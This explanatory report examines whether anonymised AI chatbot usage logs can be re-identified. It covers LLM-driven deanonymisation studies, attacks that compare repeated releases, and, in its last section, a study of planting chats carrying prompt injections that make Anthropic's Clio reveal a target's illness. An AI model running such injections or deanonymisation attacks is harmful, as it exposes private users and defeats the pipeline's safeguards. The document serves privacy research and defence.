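Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". According to Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, a spokesperson added that the company follows rigorous de-identification protocols in research where people expect anonymity. Li points out that the full consent process isn't public, and that the script for the general workforce interviews included the promise that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Whichever side is right about the interviews, Anthropic's defence wouldn't work for ordinary usage logs, because a user like Aoife never agreed to have her chats published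 and nobody warned her to leave out her job.

Later attacks on the same interviews produced similar results. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on 33 of the scientists' transcripts. The system named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) covered all 1,250 interviews and counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. It found 43 matches (3.4%), with a higher rate among scientists than in the other groups. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm these matches, because the true identities aren't public.

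Two experiments avoided this problem by using people whose identities the researchers already knew. Lermen and colleagues used 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. One model summarised each user's comments and removed names, account handles and links, and a second model searched the web for the person. It correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best attackers each identified 47% to 48% of these people. Both groups had put a lot about themselves online, so these rates are much higher than a company should expect for its average user.

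Both experiments also weaken defences that a company might count on. One is the number of people an attacker must search through. When Lermen and colleagues looked for the Hacker News accounts of people on LinkedIn, they found 68% among 1,000 candidates and still 55% among 89,000, with 90% of guesses correct in both cases. Another defence is that AI models may refuse to help. Two of Wen and Li's five best attackers were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company's supervision. Those two and a third open-weight model also identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees without web search, using what they had learned in training.

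Ordinary chats seem to be harder to trace than interviews about work. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) chose 30 privacy-relevant ChatGPT conversations from 1,916 and masked names, email addresses and file paths. Their system correctly identified one person by combining a rough location, an employer, a research topic and the timing of events. Most of the other conversations fitted too many people to identify one. The test was small, and the logs came from at most 12 users. The system also found 10 people whose public records matched AOL search histories, out of 40 histories chosen for their repeated references to the same places, jobs or interests.

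These attacks work best on people with distinctive public careers. In Wen and Li's test, the average attacker confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, who share their film credits with large casts. Aoife has left few traces online, so a stranger with a search tool probably couldn't find her, but her landlord doesn't need to search because he has the email.

Ko and colleagues also found that a model can identify people without being asked to. They gave models two small tables, one anonymous and one with customer identifiers, that had exactly one person in common, and asked a routine business question. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. Telling the models to protect privacy cut these rates to 7% and 0%, but made them somewhat worse at the task. A vetted researcher who has an AI agent analyse a log could therefore learn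 a user's name by accident.

### Why a list of quasi-identifiers made in advance fails

Domingo-Ferrer and Torra acknowledged in 2005 that any attribute could belong on a company's list of quasi-identifiers. Exploiting an unusual attribute then took an expert and a lot of patience, but an attacker with a language model can now exploit any of them in minutes.

In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the list is incomplete. They generated medical consultations, chatbot conversations and meetings for invented people with realistic US demographics. Each text contained one direct identifier, such as a phone number, and five indirect ones, such as date of birth or occupation. The first version stated the details plainly, and the second disguised them, for example with "euhm" in the middle of a phone number. The third only implied the indirect details, as when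 someone who takes the BART train to work probably lives in California. After an anonymisation tool had processed a text, a language model tried to recover the details. The researchers counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, or enough indirect ones to leave fewer than five matching people in the United States.

| Protection | Stated plainly | Disguised | Implied |
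|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Average of 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |
| Repeated rewriting, all 15 types of detail listed | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Repeated rewriting, 5 of the 15 listed | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Repeated rewriting, Presidio's standard list | 56% | 84% | 26% |
| Two-sentence summary | 4% | 4% | 1% |

In repeated rewriting, one model attacks the text and another removes whatever identified the person. This was by far the best way to keep the full text when the rewriting model knew all 15 types of detail the attacker would look for. When it knew only five of them, the method did no better than the average tool on plainly stated details. A company preparing a real log is in a worse position, because its attackers aren't limited to 15 types of detail.

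Wen and Li tested the most common protection, masking names, places and other recognisable entities, by running Presidio on 143 of their artificial interviews in which at least one attacker had already identified the person. Presidio changed 0.42% of the characters, and at least one attacker still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. The identifying information was mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a role combined with a project and a length of time. Ko and colleagues traced one scientist through a remark about research philosophy, a topic no list of quasi-identifiers would include, because it nearly matched the wording of a public profile.

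Sometimes a property of the whole text is enough to identify a user. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) leaves non-English prompts out of one of its test sets because they were so rare that the language alone would identify the user. Aoife would have the same problem if she wrote to the assistant in Irish, even about the weather.

A company also can't calculate one leak rate that covers every attacker. *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025) tested sanitised WildChat conversations and medical texts, and the share an attacker could link to the right record varied widely with the facts the attacker started with.

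### What still works after grouping

All these attacks targeted transcripts or profiles that each described one person, even after redaction had removed some details. None of the studies tested attacks on averaged records, so their success rates don't apply directly to microaggregation. How far they apply depends on what the company releases for each group.

Averaged numbers give the strongest protection, because even a perfect attacker can't tell k identical rows apart. Slightly distorting each record gives weak protection. In another of Ko and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 had to find a Netflix user among 1,000 from two film ratings, with scores that could be off by one star and dates by three weeks. It succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for an older method designed for the task.

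If the company averages ages and session counts but leaves the conversations as they are, an attacker can ignore the averages. Wen and Li tested something close to this when they replaced identifying details with plausible false ones. The attack's average success rate fell from 75% to 34%, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still chose the person who fit the remaining details. An average a few years off someone's true age would be even easier to overlook. False details can also lead an attacker to the wrong person, which in Wen and Li's view shifts the harm to somebody else. If a release gives every member of a group the group's most common topic, user E's colleague might wrongly conclude that E talks about self-harm.

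Releasing a typical real conversation from each group exposes its writer to every attack in this section, just as releasing any other raw conversation would. With a million users in groups of five, the company would release 200,000 conversations. If attackers could trace 3.4% of them, as Wen and Li did with the interviews, they would identify almost 7,000 people. The real number could be much lower, because most chats reveal less about a person's career than those interviews did, and a conversation from the middle of a group should be less distinctive than most. But the company could find out which users were exposed only by running the attack itself.

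How well a summary protects people depends on what it describes. Krčo and colleagues used a prompt from Anthropic's Clio that told a model to state the topic of a text in at most two sentences, without names or places. This reduced re-identification to 4% or less. Of the tools that kept the full text, only repeated rewriting with the complete list did better, and only slightly, on plainly stated details. The test used only 50 texts, and the attacker looked for a fixed set of details and had no web search. Lermen and colleagues' system identified 67% of the Hacker News users from summaries, but these were profiles of individuals, with career history, interests and demographics. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different people and measures of success, but a summary of a request clearly leaves an attacker less to search for than a summary of a person.

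A summary of a whole group should be safer than either if it contains only details true of at least k users, but those details can still be narrow enough to search for. Suppose a summary reads "doctoral students in Galway who study seaweed toxins ask how to hide gaps in their data", and the group has five members. A model with web search could find the university's staff pages in a minute. If those pages list six such students, anyone who reads the summary can be 83% sure that any given one of them asked. The group's size gave the five some protection as long as finding the six names took effort. To restore that protection, the company would have to check how many people in the world fit each summary, as well as how many are in the group.

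The company could attack its own release before anyone else does, and remove whatever the attack exploits. Wen and Li trained a small model to mark the passages that had helped earlier attackers. Deleting those passages, 2.6% of the text, cut average success from 75% to 35%, while masking names cut it to 62%. Such a test covers only the models and public information available at the time. Li left a seventh transcript out of her count, although the model matched it with very high confidence, because the paper it described was probably still under review. The search had already found earlier papers by mostly the same authors. Once the new paper comes out, anyone with a copy of the interviews can complete the match.

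## What changes when logs follow the same users over time?

A log that follows the same users for months creates two problems. Within a single release, long histories are hard to group. When a company releases logs repeatedly, an outsider can compare the releases and learn something that none of them reveals alone.

### Averaging histories that share a clock

Microaggregation works well on histories that a company can line up in time. Household electricity is the easiest case because every smart meter takes its readings at the same half-hours. A year of readings is a row of 17,520 numbers, and MDAV can group households as it grouped the nine users.

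*Forecasting Anonymized Electricity Load Profiles* tested this on 1,000 London households at 15 values of k, from 2 to 1,000. The researchers trained forecasting programs on each group's average profile to predict the group's consumption for the next day. They then multiplied each forecast by k and added the results to forecast the total for all the households. Most programs did no worse with averaged profiles than with the originals, and several did better. The most accurate one, a neural network called NBEATS, had a 78% lower average error at k = 50 than on the original profiles, because averaging smooths out single households' erratic swings. Information loss rose steeply up to about k = 15 and then levelled off, so the researchers conclude that anonymising beyond that point causes little further loss.

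Averaging was almost certain to pass this test, however, because it doesn't change the total for the whole file. At k = 1,000 the release is a single profile, which still gives the right total but shows nothing about any one household. The levelling-off probably means that most of the differences between households had already disappeared by k = 15. The researchers didn't test forecasts for single households. A safety researcher could use data like this to predict the number of conversations about self-harm next month, but not to learn what individual users do after a refusal.

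### Lining up movements and chats

Movement traces are harder to average than electricity readings, because phones record positions at irregular times. The survey *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (2019) describes one solution. The publisher estimates where each person was between recorded points by assuming they moved in a straight line at a steady speed, removes points until every trace in a group has positions for the same moments, and averages the positions at each moment. The averaged route can be one that nobody took, such as a straight line across a lake.

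*Microaggregation- and Permutation-Based Anonymization of Mobility Data*, by Domingo-Ferrer and Trujillo-Rasua, combines microaggregation with swapping to avoid inventing places. *Privacy in RFID and mobile objects* (2013) describes a method of this kind, SwapLocations, which synchronises the traces only to measure how far apart they are. It then forms groups of k traces and swaps the original points between traces in the same group. Each released route therefore consists of real points, but no user followed that route.

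*A Trajectory K-Anonymity Model Based on Point Density and Partition* (2023) uses a technique that biologists developed to compare DNA. It aligns two traces in the way that loses the least information when they are merged. For a whole group, it starts with the longest trace and merges the others into it, from longest to shortest. This is the closest model for chats, which don't share a clock either. A company could reduce each session to a topic and align the topics. Aoife's week would become housing, health, phone access, travel.

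But order makes histories much more distinctive. With ten topics, a user's ten sessions can form 92,378 combinations if order doesn't matter, or about one for every 11 users in a log of a million users. If order does matter, there are ten billion possible sequences, or 10,000 for every user. The company could ignore the order, but safety researchers need it to see that Aoife claimed to own the phone after the assistant refused and before it helped.

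Chats also refer back to earlier sessions. If Aoife asks for a train ticket on Friday and says she needs a break from the damp flat, she repeats a detail from Monday's conversation, and blurring that conversation no longer hides it. An assistant that remembers earlier sessions can also repeat such details in its replies.

People also reveal their identities gradually. Ko and colleagues traced a person through masked ChatGPT logs using clues that each narrowed the list of candidates, though no single clue was identifying by itself. A company that checked one conversation at a time could have let every clue through.

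### How few points single someone out

Research on movement has measured how quickly such details add up. OODA Loop's *Unique in the Crowd* (2013) reprints the summary of the best-known study, which covered 1.5 million people over 15 months. Four points, each an hour and the area around a phone mast, were enough to single out 95% of them. Uniqueness fell only with about the one-tenth power of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser would reduce the number of unique people by only about a fifth.

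Having more people in the dataset doesn't help much either. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) estimated that four location points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. The guaranteed minimum was only 22% with four points, but it rose to 87% with five.

The number of location points the attacker knows matters most. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) reports that in 100,000 traces from Japan, one point singled out about 13% of people and two points about 97%. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that blurring locations to 2.8 km reduced the share of unique people from 75% to 40% when the attacker knew four points, but only from 80% to 64% when the attacker knew eight.

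The counterpart in a usage log is a topic and the time the user raised it. Aoife's landlord knows one such point, Monday's letter about damp. A friend who has heard about the letter and Friday's train ticket knows two.

These figures describe raw traces. K-anonymity removes uniqueness by definition, so the figures mainly show how much a company would have to distort the data. Mishra and Fiore (2026), in *k-scale*, were the first to k-anonymise a million real traces, from two weeks of phone records in Senegal. Their program replaces each exact point with a box in space and time that also covers points from other people's traces. At k = 2, the average error was 3.1 km and about three hours. The distance error was 5.8 km when the program had only 1,000 people's traces, so a company with many users would have an advantage. Accuracy didn't drop much even at k = 10. Mishra and Fiore stress that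 this only stops an attacker from linking a person to a single record, and they don't address other attacks.

A three-hour error may be acceptable in a study of travel between cities, but in a chat log it could put a refusal and the user's next attempt in the same time interval, so researchers could no longer tell which came first.

A company could avoid long histories by deleting the identifier that connects a user's conversations, but others may still be able to reconnect them from the text. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* treated the most recent quarter of two sets of real chats as anonymous and tried to match them to earlier chats by known users, using embeddings to find the closest conversations. The researchers linked at least one anonymous conversation to the right person for 50–75% of programmers who used coding agents, and for up to about 10% of WildChat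 users. With the same matching settings, they wrongly claimed a match for 10% of the users who had no earlier chats in the data. The programmer result comes from only about 30 people. Tools that rewrote the style or replaced names with placeholders made almost no difference.

### Comparing two releases

The habits that connect a user's conversations also help an attacker who has two releases. In an intersection attack, the attacker finds the target's group in each release and keeps only the confidential values that the groups share. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives the example of two hospitals in one city that each publish k-anonymous records. Alice's employer knows that she is 28 and has been to both hospitals. Her age and postal code fit four rows in the first file, which list AIDS, heart disease and viral infections,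 and six rows in the second, which list AIDS, tuberculosis, flu and cancer. Because AIDS is the only condition in both lists, her employer can infer that she has it.

User E's colleague could do the same. In the first release, the topics in E's group are coding, coding and legal. If the topics in E's group three months later are cooking, homework and legal, the colleague can infer that E asks about legal matters, because legal is the only topic in both groups.

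The attack works only if the publisher releases exact confidential values and the attacker finds the right group. Microaggregation makes finding the right group less certain. Ganta and colleagues chose the group whose average was closest to the target, and this was right for about 70% of people in census data.

An attacker can find the same user again only if the user's habits last, and they seem to. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot for up to six months in 2024 and called their habits "overwhelmingly sticky". Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as changes in individual users over time. The study used broad measures, such as sentence length, type of task and subject area, but a company would probably group users on similar measures.

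How much a second release reveals depends mainly on how many confidential values there are. Take groups of k = 10 and 1,000 equally likely values. The target has nine companions in each release, which makes 81 pairs with one companion from each. Each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a value, so the number of values that the two groups share by chance, besides the target's own, is about

(k − 1)² / 1,000 = 0.08

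In about 92% of cases, the target's value would be the only one left. The table shows how many other values remain possible on average when k = 10.

| Possible values | After one release | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 8.6 | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 9.0 | 0.08 | Under 0.001 |

Releasing 20 broad topics is much safer than releasing 1,000 narrow ones, but the advantage doesn't last long if the company publishes every quarter.

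The estimate assumes that the attacker finds the right group each time, that values are unrelated to the attributes used for grouping, that the company forms each group independently and with different people around the target, and that the target's value hasn't changed. Some of these assumptions make the attack look too strong. If habits are stable, MDAV may put many of the same people together again, and the groups will then share those people's values as well as the target's. If behaviour predicts topic, new members will also tend to have the same topics as the people they replaced. And if the target's value has changed, the groups may have no value in common, or only somebody else's, which the attacker would then wrongly attribute to the target.

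Ganta and colleagues tested the attack on two census files in which these assumptions didn't hold, with occupation as the confidential value. From each file they drew two samples that had 5,000 people in common, and anonymised the samples separately. They assumed the attacker always found the right group, which overstates the danger for microaggregation. At k = 5, the attack revealed the exact occupation of around 12% of the shared people in the file with 14 occupations, and around 60% in the file with 247. When Mondrian formed the groups, an attacker could narrow the possible occupations to four or fewer for about 95% of the shared people in the second file, although the groups had almost 40 members on average.

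L-diversity and t-closeness reduced the exposure but didn't stop the attack, because two groups with varied values can still share only one. They also required much larger groups. In the file with 247 occupations, the average group had 45 members at k = 10, close to 450 when Ganta and colleagues added 5-diversity, and close to 1,300 when they added t-closeness with t = 0.4.

### Subtracting one table from another

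A company that publishes only counts faces a related attack called differencing. One table might show that 12 users in Munster had a stalking flag, while another shows that 11 users in Munster outside Ennis had one. Both counts are above a minimum of ten, but subtracting one from the other reveals that exactly one user in Ennis was flagged. Research teams that request different breakdowns of the same log under the Digital Services Act could unintentionally produce such tables.

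Disguising small counts isn't always enough. *iLBA* (Hwang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a common rule that randomly changes every count below five to zero or five. In its example, five age bands have true counts of 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, and an office publishes 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0. Readers who know the rule can tell that each band shown as 5 contains at least one person. If the office also releases the true total of six, only two people are left to allocate. None of the four bands can then contain more than three people, so readers know that all four counts are below five.

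Hwang and colleagues propose blurring the total as well, so that at least five true totals remain possible. Their program would release 8 instead of 6. In one table from an artificial census of a million people, it changed 83% of counts by two or less and none by more than six. South Korea's statistics ministry uses the method for its online maps. The method protects tables built from one fixed dataset, but a usage log changes between releases.

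### Keeping the same values around each user

Xiao and Tao's *m-Invariance* addresses repeated releases of a changing dataset. In its example, a hospital publishes the past six months of diagnoses every quarter, and Bob appears in two releases. The diagnoses in his group are dyspepsia and bronchitis in the first release, and dyspepsia and gastritis in the second, so he must have dyspepsia. Choosing a different second group couldn't have prevented this, because the only patient with bronchitis had dropped out of the file, and any truthful second release would therefore have ruled out bronchitis for Bob.

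M-invariance requires each group to have at least m members, all with different confidential values. It also requires a person's group to contain the same set of values in every release that includes that person. Comparing releases then never shortens the list of values the person might have, and the attacker's confidence stays at or below 1/m. If the file lacks a value that the set needs, the publisher adds a counterfeit record. The hospital would put an invented patient with bronchitis in Bob's group. It would also publish the number of counterfeits in each group, but not which records they are, so that researchers can correct their counts.

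Xiao and Tao simulated a file of 200,000 Americans in which 5,000 to 40,000 people were new at each release. Under ordinary 2-diversity, someone who compared all the releases could learn the exact occupation of nearly 100,000 people. M-invariance with m = 10 needed at most 12 counterfeit records in any release when 5,000 people changed each time, and the typical error in researchers' counts was 10% or less.

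The method would suit usage logs poorly. It works only if no value belongs to more than 1/m of the users who join between releases. If 99% of new users have no safety flag, a company can't achieve even m = 2. Topics are more varied, but if 40% of new users mainly want help with writing, m can't exceed 2.

The method also assumes that a person's value stays the same. Li and Zhou (2008), in *Challenging More Updates*, studied the harder problem of records whose values change, which is normal for chatbot users. If someone in a group whose topics are coding, legal and cooking starts to talk mainly about self-harm, the company can't both report the new topic truthfully and keep the old set of topics.

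### When users join, leave or delete their data

Changes in membership can expose people even if the company keeps the rest of each group together. If a new topic appears in a group when someone joins, it is probably that person's topic. Likewise, a topic that disappears when someone leaves was probably theirs.

Averages can be even more revealing, because removing a user's data can expose her exact figure. Suppose four users average 17 sessions a week, or 68 in total. One deletes her account, and the company reissues the file for the same month without her. The remaining three average 15, or 45 in total, so she had 23. Both groups satisfy k = 3, but anyone who knows she was the one who left can do this calculation.

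The company could keep deleted users in later releases to avoid this. Xiao and Tao considered the idea for hospital records and rejected it, because the file would keep growing and the protection might fail against someone who knew when a person had left. An AI company would also break its promise to users who had deleted their chats. If it removes them, outsiders who kept the earlier release can still compare it with the later one.

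### Fixing the groups or releasing only once

A simpler defence than m-invariance is to form the groups once and keep them. The target is then grouped with the same users in every release, so comparing releases reveals nothing new as long as nobody's value changes. Hicke and Tomlinson observed stable habits, which suggests that the averages would stay fairly accurate for users who remain.

However, the groups would shrink as users left. If 5% of users leave each quarter, only 60% of groups of ten would still have all their members after one quarter, and 13% after a year. The company would have to delete groups that became too small, fill them with counterfeit users, or start with larger groups and lose more information. Newcomers would need groups of their own, and unusual ones might wait a long time for enough similar users to join. Researchers could therefore miss the people who matter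 most for spotting trends. Hicke and Tomlinson, for example, found that overall use of Copilot changed mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones.

Fixed groups also don't hide changes in what their members do. If a group of ten has no safety flags in January and one in April, an acquaintance who knows that one member had a crisis in March can guess that the flag is theirs.

If a company releases its logs only once, outsiders can't compare releases. But researchers also couldn't tell whether a new safeguard had reduced misuse or whether a new jailbreak was spreading, and the logs would soon describe a model that few people still used.

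A company also has no control over what its competitors publish. The two hospitals in Alice's example each released their data only once, and neither knew how the other had grouped its patients. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Claude for the same problem could be exposed in the same way, and m-invariance wouldn't help, because it requires each company to see the other's groups. Ganta and colleagues recommend differential privacy here, because its protection weakens by a calculable amount with each release, even when the publishers don't coordinate.

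## Do minimum group sizes hold when an attacker can add its own chats?

The attackers described so far could only read what a company released. But anyone can open a chatbot account, and whatever they type enters the log before the company forms its groups. In an active attack, the attacker uses this to place their own records in the target's group.

K-anonymity protects the target only if the attacker cannot recognise the other k−1 records in the group. An attacker who created those records can rule them out, so the remaining one must be the target's.

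Suppose an acquaintance of user I, from the nine-user table, knows that user I has about 24 sessions a week and sends about three-quarters of messages after midnight. The acquaintance opens two accounts and uses each for exactly 24 sessions a week, with 75% of messages after midnight. MDAV then has 11 accounts to group, with k = 3. It starts with user A, who is farthest from the average, and then takes user I, who is farthest from A. User I's nearest neighbours are now the two fake accounts instead of H and G, so MDAV groups user I with them. The release shows three identical rows for this group, each with the average of 23.7 sessions and 76% of messages after midnight.

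The three accounts had 71 sessions. The acquaintance made 48 of them, so user I had 23. The same subtraction gives user I's exact share of late messages, 78%. If the acquaintance used the fake accounts to talk about cooking and gardening, the third topic in the group, self-harm, must be user I's. L-diversity doesn't prevent this, because a group with three different topics passes even with l = 3.

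User I is easy to isolate because MDAV starts at the edges of the data. If the acquaintance aimed two fake accounts at user E, in the middle, they would end up in a group with D, E and F, which still has three real users. The acquaintance would need more accounts to isolate E, but even a partial attack weakens the protection. If 40 of a group's 50 members are fake, the target is one of only ten real people.

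### Accounts are not people

This weakness was known before k-anonymity was introduced. Denning's 1980 paper, *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries*, reviewed attacks on databases that answered questions about groups of people. Many of these databases gave no answer if fewer than k records matched the question. Denning considered this rule easy to defeat, because a questioner could include other people's records with a small group's, then subtract their contribution from the answer. Attackers could also get around another protection, rounded answers, by adding dummy records to the database.

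In *Publishing Search Logs*, Götz, Machanavajjhala and colleagues (2009) applied the argument to the k-anonymity methods that others had proposed after AOL's release. Adar's rule and Motwani and Nabar's method count user IDs, as does a third method, which shortens keywords until each occurs in at least k search histories. But one person can have several accounts, and several people can share one. An attacker can open many accounts and submit the same fake queries from all of them, so that a real user's searches match only the attacker's.

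Adar's rule lets an attacker test a guess by adding queries of his own. Suppose a search engine publishes every query that came from at least ten accounts, and Aoife's landlord suspects that she wants to report him. He searches for his own name and "housing inspector" from nine accounts. If the query appears in the release, somebody else made it too, and he can guess who. He has to guess the exact words, which is feasible for a short search query but not for a long chat. If a system groups chats by meaning, however, he no longer needs the exact words.

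### How Clio forms its groups

The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, developed at Anthropic. The company has since renamed it Anthropic Insights, and it is the tool that the Stanford, Oxford and METR researchers used in the spring 2026 pilot. Each team received results from Anthropic based on about 250,000 conversations. Clio works in five steps:

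1. A small language model reads each conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as what the user asked for, without including personal details.
2. Clio converts the answers into embeddings and sorts similar ones into groups with k-means, a standard method that divides data into a chosen number of groups.
3. It discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description.
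5. Another model rates the privacy of each description from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those rated 1 or 2.

Clio resembles microaggregation in that it replaces a group of similar conversations with one typical description. Unlike microaggregation, it releases no records, so readers can't follow a single conversation or user. Clio forms its groups with k-means, which doesn't guarantee a minimum group size the way the microaggregation algorithm MDAV does. Clio therefore deletes small groups instead of adding members to them.

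The minimum size plays the same role as k, but Tamkin and colleagues don't claim that Clio provides k-anonymity, because formal guarantees are hard to apply to free-text descriptions. They rely instead on several imperfect layers of protection, which they tested together. Anthropic's help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, says the thresholds require each insight to represent "a meaningful diversity of users", but Clio counts accounts rather than people.

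To test the layers, Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 5,000 conversations and had a language model rate the privacy of the text at each stage. About 10% of the original conversations received a 1 or 2, meaning they could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. After the first step, this fell to about 1.5%. Almost all the final descriptions received a 5, and the rest received a 4.

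This is good evidence that Clio removes names and other obvious identifiers from ordinary conversations. But nobody in the test tried to make it fail, and the rating model used the same scale as the model in step 5, so both could miss the same things. That model was 98% accurate on 1,237 test descriptions. About half were safe descriptions to which people and models had added fictional private details, such as names and addresses. An attacker who already knows the target may be able to identify them from much less than a name.

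### Planting chats around a patient's

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested Clio against an active attack. They built their own copy from the published prompts and loaded 1,000 conversations from WildChat. They then added a chat in which an invented patient gave their age, gender, symptoms and an illness from their medical history. The attacker knows the age, the gender and one symptom, and tries to find out which of 47 listed illnesses is in the chat.

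The copy of Clio has a minimum group size of 50, so the attacker plants 49 chats that resemble the target's. Clio discards the group if it contains only those 49. If Clio puts the target's chat in the same group, the group reaches 50 and Clio describes it. The minimum is meant to hide the target among strangers, but here it makes the group appear only when the target is in it.

A description of 50 chats would normally leave out one patient's illness, so the planted chats also contain prompt injections, which are text that a language model follows as if it were instructions. One injection gets the first model to pass the planted text on without rewriting it. Another gets the model that writes the description to include the medical history. The attacker then searches the released descriptions for one that matches the target. If none does, the attacker guesses the illness from the known facts.

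Annamalai and colleagues ran the attack on 100 invented patients, one at a time, with four families of language models doing Clio's work.

| Result for 100 target chats | Qwen | Gemma | LLaMA | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted chats joined the target's group | 89% | 46% | 52% | 43% |
| Correct illness, using a keyword search | 71% | 37% | 37% | 34% |
| Correct illness, using a language model to read the descriptions | 81% | 44% | 42% | 39% |
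| Correct illness, guessing without Clio's output | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% |

The success rates include lucky guesses, so they don't show how often Clio revealed the illness. Annamalai and colleagues therefore ran a version of the keyword attack that answers only when a description mentions an illness. With Claude models, it named an illness for 17 of the 100 patients, and all 17 answers were correct. With Qwen, it named one for 65, and 98% were correct. This means the attacker knows which answers to trust. Guesses about the same patients were right only 16% to 24% of the time.

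Much of the leakage began in the first step. The first model was told to leave out personal information, but 49% of Claude's answers and 73% of Qwen's still included the illness. If the illness is left out at this step, it can't leak later, however many chats the attacker plants. Claude models may have done better than Qwen partly because Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for them.

The automated privacy check didn't catch any of the successful attacks. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack extracted an illness from 163 groups across the four model families, and the checking model gave none of their descriptions a failing score of 1 or 2. It gave more than half of them a 5, with the explanation that they contained no names or places and that ages, genders and symptoms are common. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the checker for every family made no difference. The check tests whether a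 stranger could identify someone from the description, but the attacker already knows about the person and only needs to recognise them.

Human reviewers might notice a description that is mostly about one patient, so Annamalai and colleagues wrote a version of the attack in which the description names the illness as part of an unrelated request. With Claude models, the share of descriptions that mentioned the patient's age, gender or symptoms fell from 100% to about 15%, and the attack worked on 25 of 100 patients, compared with 26 for the original version. They didn't show the descriptions to human reviewers, so they don't know how many would have passed review.

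The attack also works outside medicine. In a smaller test, the attacker knew a company's name and the kind of app it was building, and tried to get the secret key for its web hosting. The attack with Claude models recovered the key from 56 of 100 chats. These chats were unusually easy targets because each asked the assistant to reproduce the key exactly.

Clio groups conversations, which limits what one attack can reveal. If Aoife's landlord planted chats about damp, he might expose more of her conversation from Monday, but her blood test is in a separate conversation from Tuesday. If a company described groups of users instead of groups of conversations, the same attack could expose everything the first model wrote about her week.

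### Would it work on Anthropic's own system?

The test was in some ways too favourable to the attacker. The patients' chats were artificial, and each contained a clear set of medical facts. The attacker knew which models Clio used and which illnesses were possible. The copy of Clio used an older Claude model for the first step, and a newer one might resist the injections better. But Annamalai and colleagues think better-designed injections would succeed more often.

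The size of the log matters more than any of these points. In a larger log, Clio has more real chats to group with the target's, so the planted chats end up in the target's group less often. Annamalai and colleagues repeated the test with an attacker who knew five symptoms. With Claude models, the attack extracted the illness of 26% of patients when the log held 1,000 chats, 8% when it held 10,000 and 2% when it held 100,000.

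That last figure is two patients out of 100, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. An attacker who knows five symptoms can already guess the illness correctly about half the time, so at this scale the attack hardly improves the average success rate. It still exposes the few patients it works on, because the attacker can be certain of their illnesses.

Random sampling is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic draws each study's conversations at random from a much larger number. If it took 1 in every 100, an attacker who needs 49 planted chats in the sample would have to plant about 4,900. At 1 in 10,000, they would have to plant about 490,000. They could do this with enough money and accounts, but they can't make Anthropic pick the target's chat. At 1 in 100, there is a 99% chance that the sample doesn't include it.

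Sampling also makes the number of planted chats hard to control. If more than 49 are sampled, Clio describes the group whether or not the target's chat is in it. The model that writes the description reads only some of the group's chats, so it may not see the target's. In the test with 100,000 chats and Claude models, 1,000 planted chats joined the target's group in 9% of cases. The model read 50 chats per group, so it would have seen the target's chat about 5% of the time. The chance of both happening is less than 1 in 200, even if the target's chat is in the sample.

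Anthropic considered this kind of attack in the privacy threat model it published in August 2026, in *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”*. It concluded that planting chats is possible, "but so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic publishes a study's sampling window only afterwards, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant chats or what question the researchers were asking. The planted chats would also have to be sampled, group together tightly and pass automated and human review.

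Anthropic also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London attack the pilot's results for two weeks, with $1,000 of Claude credits. They couldn't identify any user. But they received the finished descriptions and couldn't add chats to the sample, which Anthropic had already drawn. The audit is therefore evidence about attackers who only read a release, not those who also add their own chats.

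Annamalai and colleagues had reported the weakness to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and restricting access to Clio. They think the pilot's threat model overlooks attackers that the pilot itself creates, because outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance. Anthropic considers malicious researchers only as people who might design a harmful study and treats those who plant chats as outsiders, but a researcher could also plant chats. METR, for example, needed conversations from before and after a Claude release, so anyone who knew its plan could have estimated the sampling window.

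They also argue that planting millions of conversations is realistic, citing a September 2026 Anthropic threat report as evidence that malicious actors already do it routinely. Tamkin and colleagues' original Clio paper describes networks of automated accounts that sent Claude large numbers of similar requests, including one in which many accounts used the same complex prompt for sexual role-play. Such networks can clearly operate, but Anthropic used Clio to find these ones and then banned them. It found them in safety investigations, where it turns off the minimum group sizes and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts.

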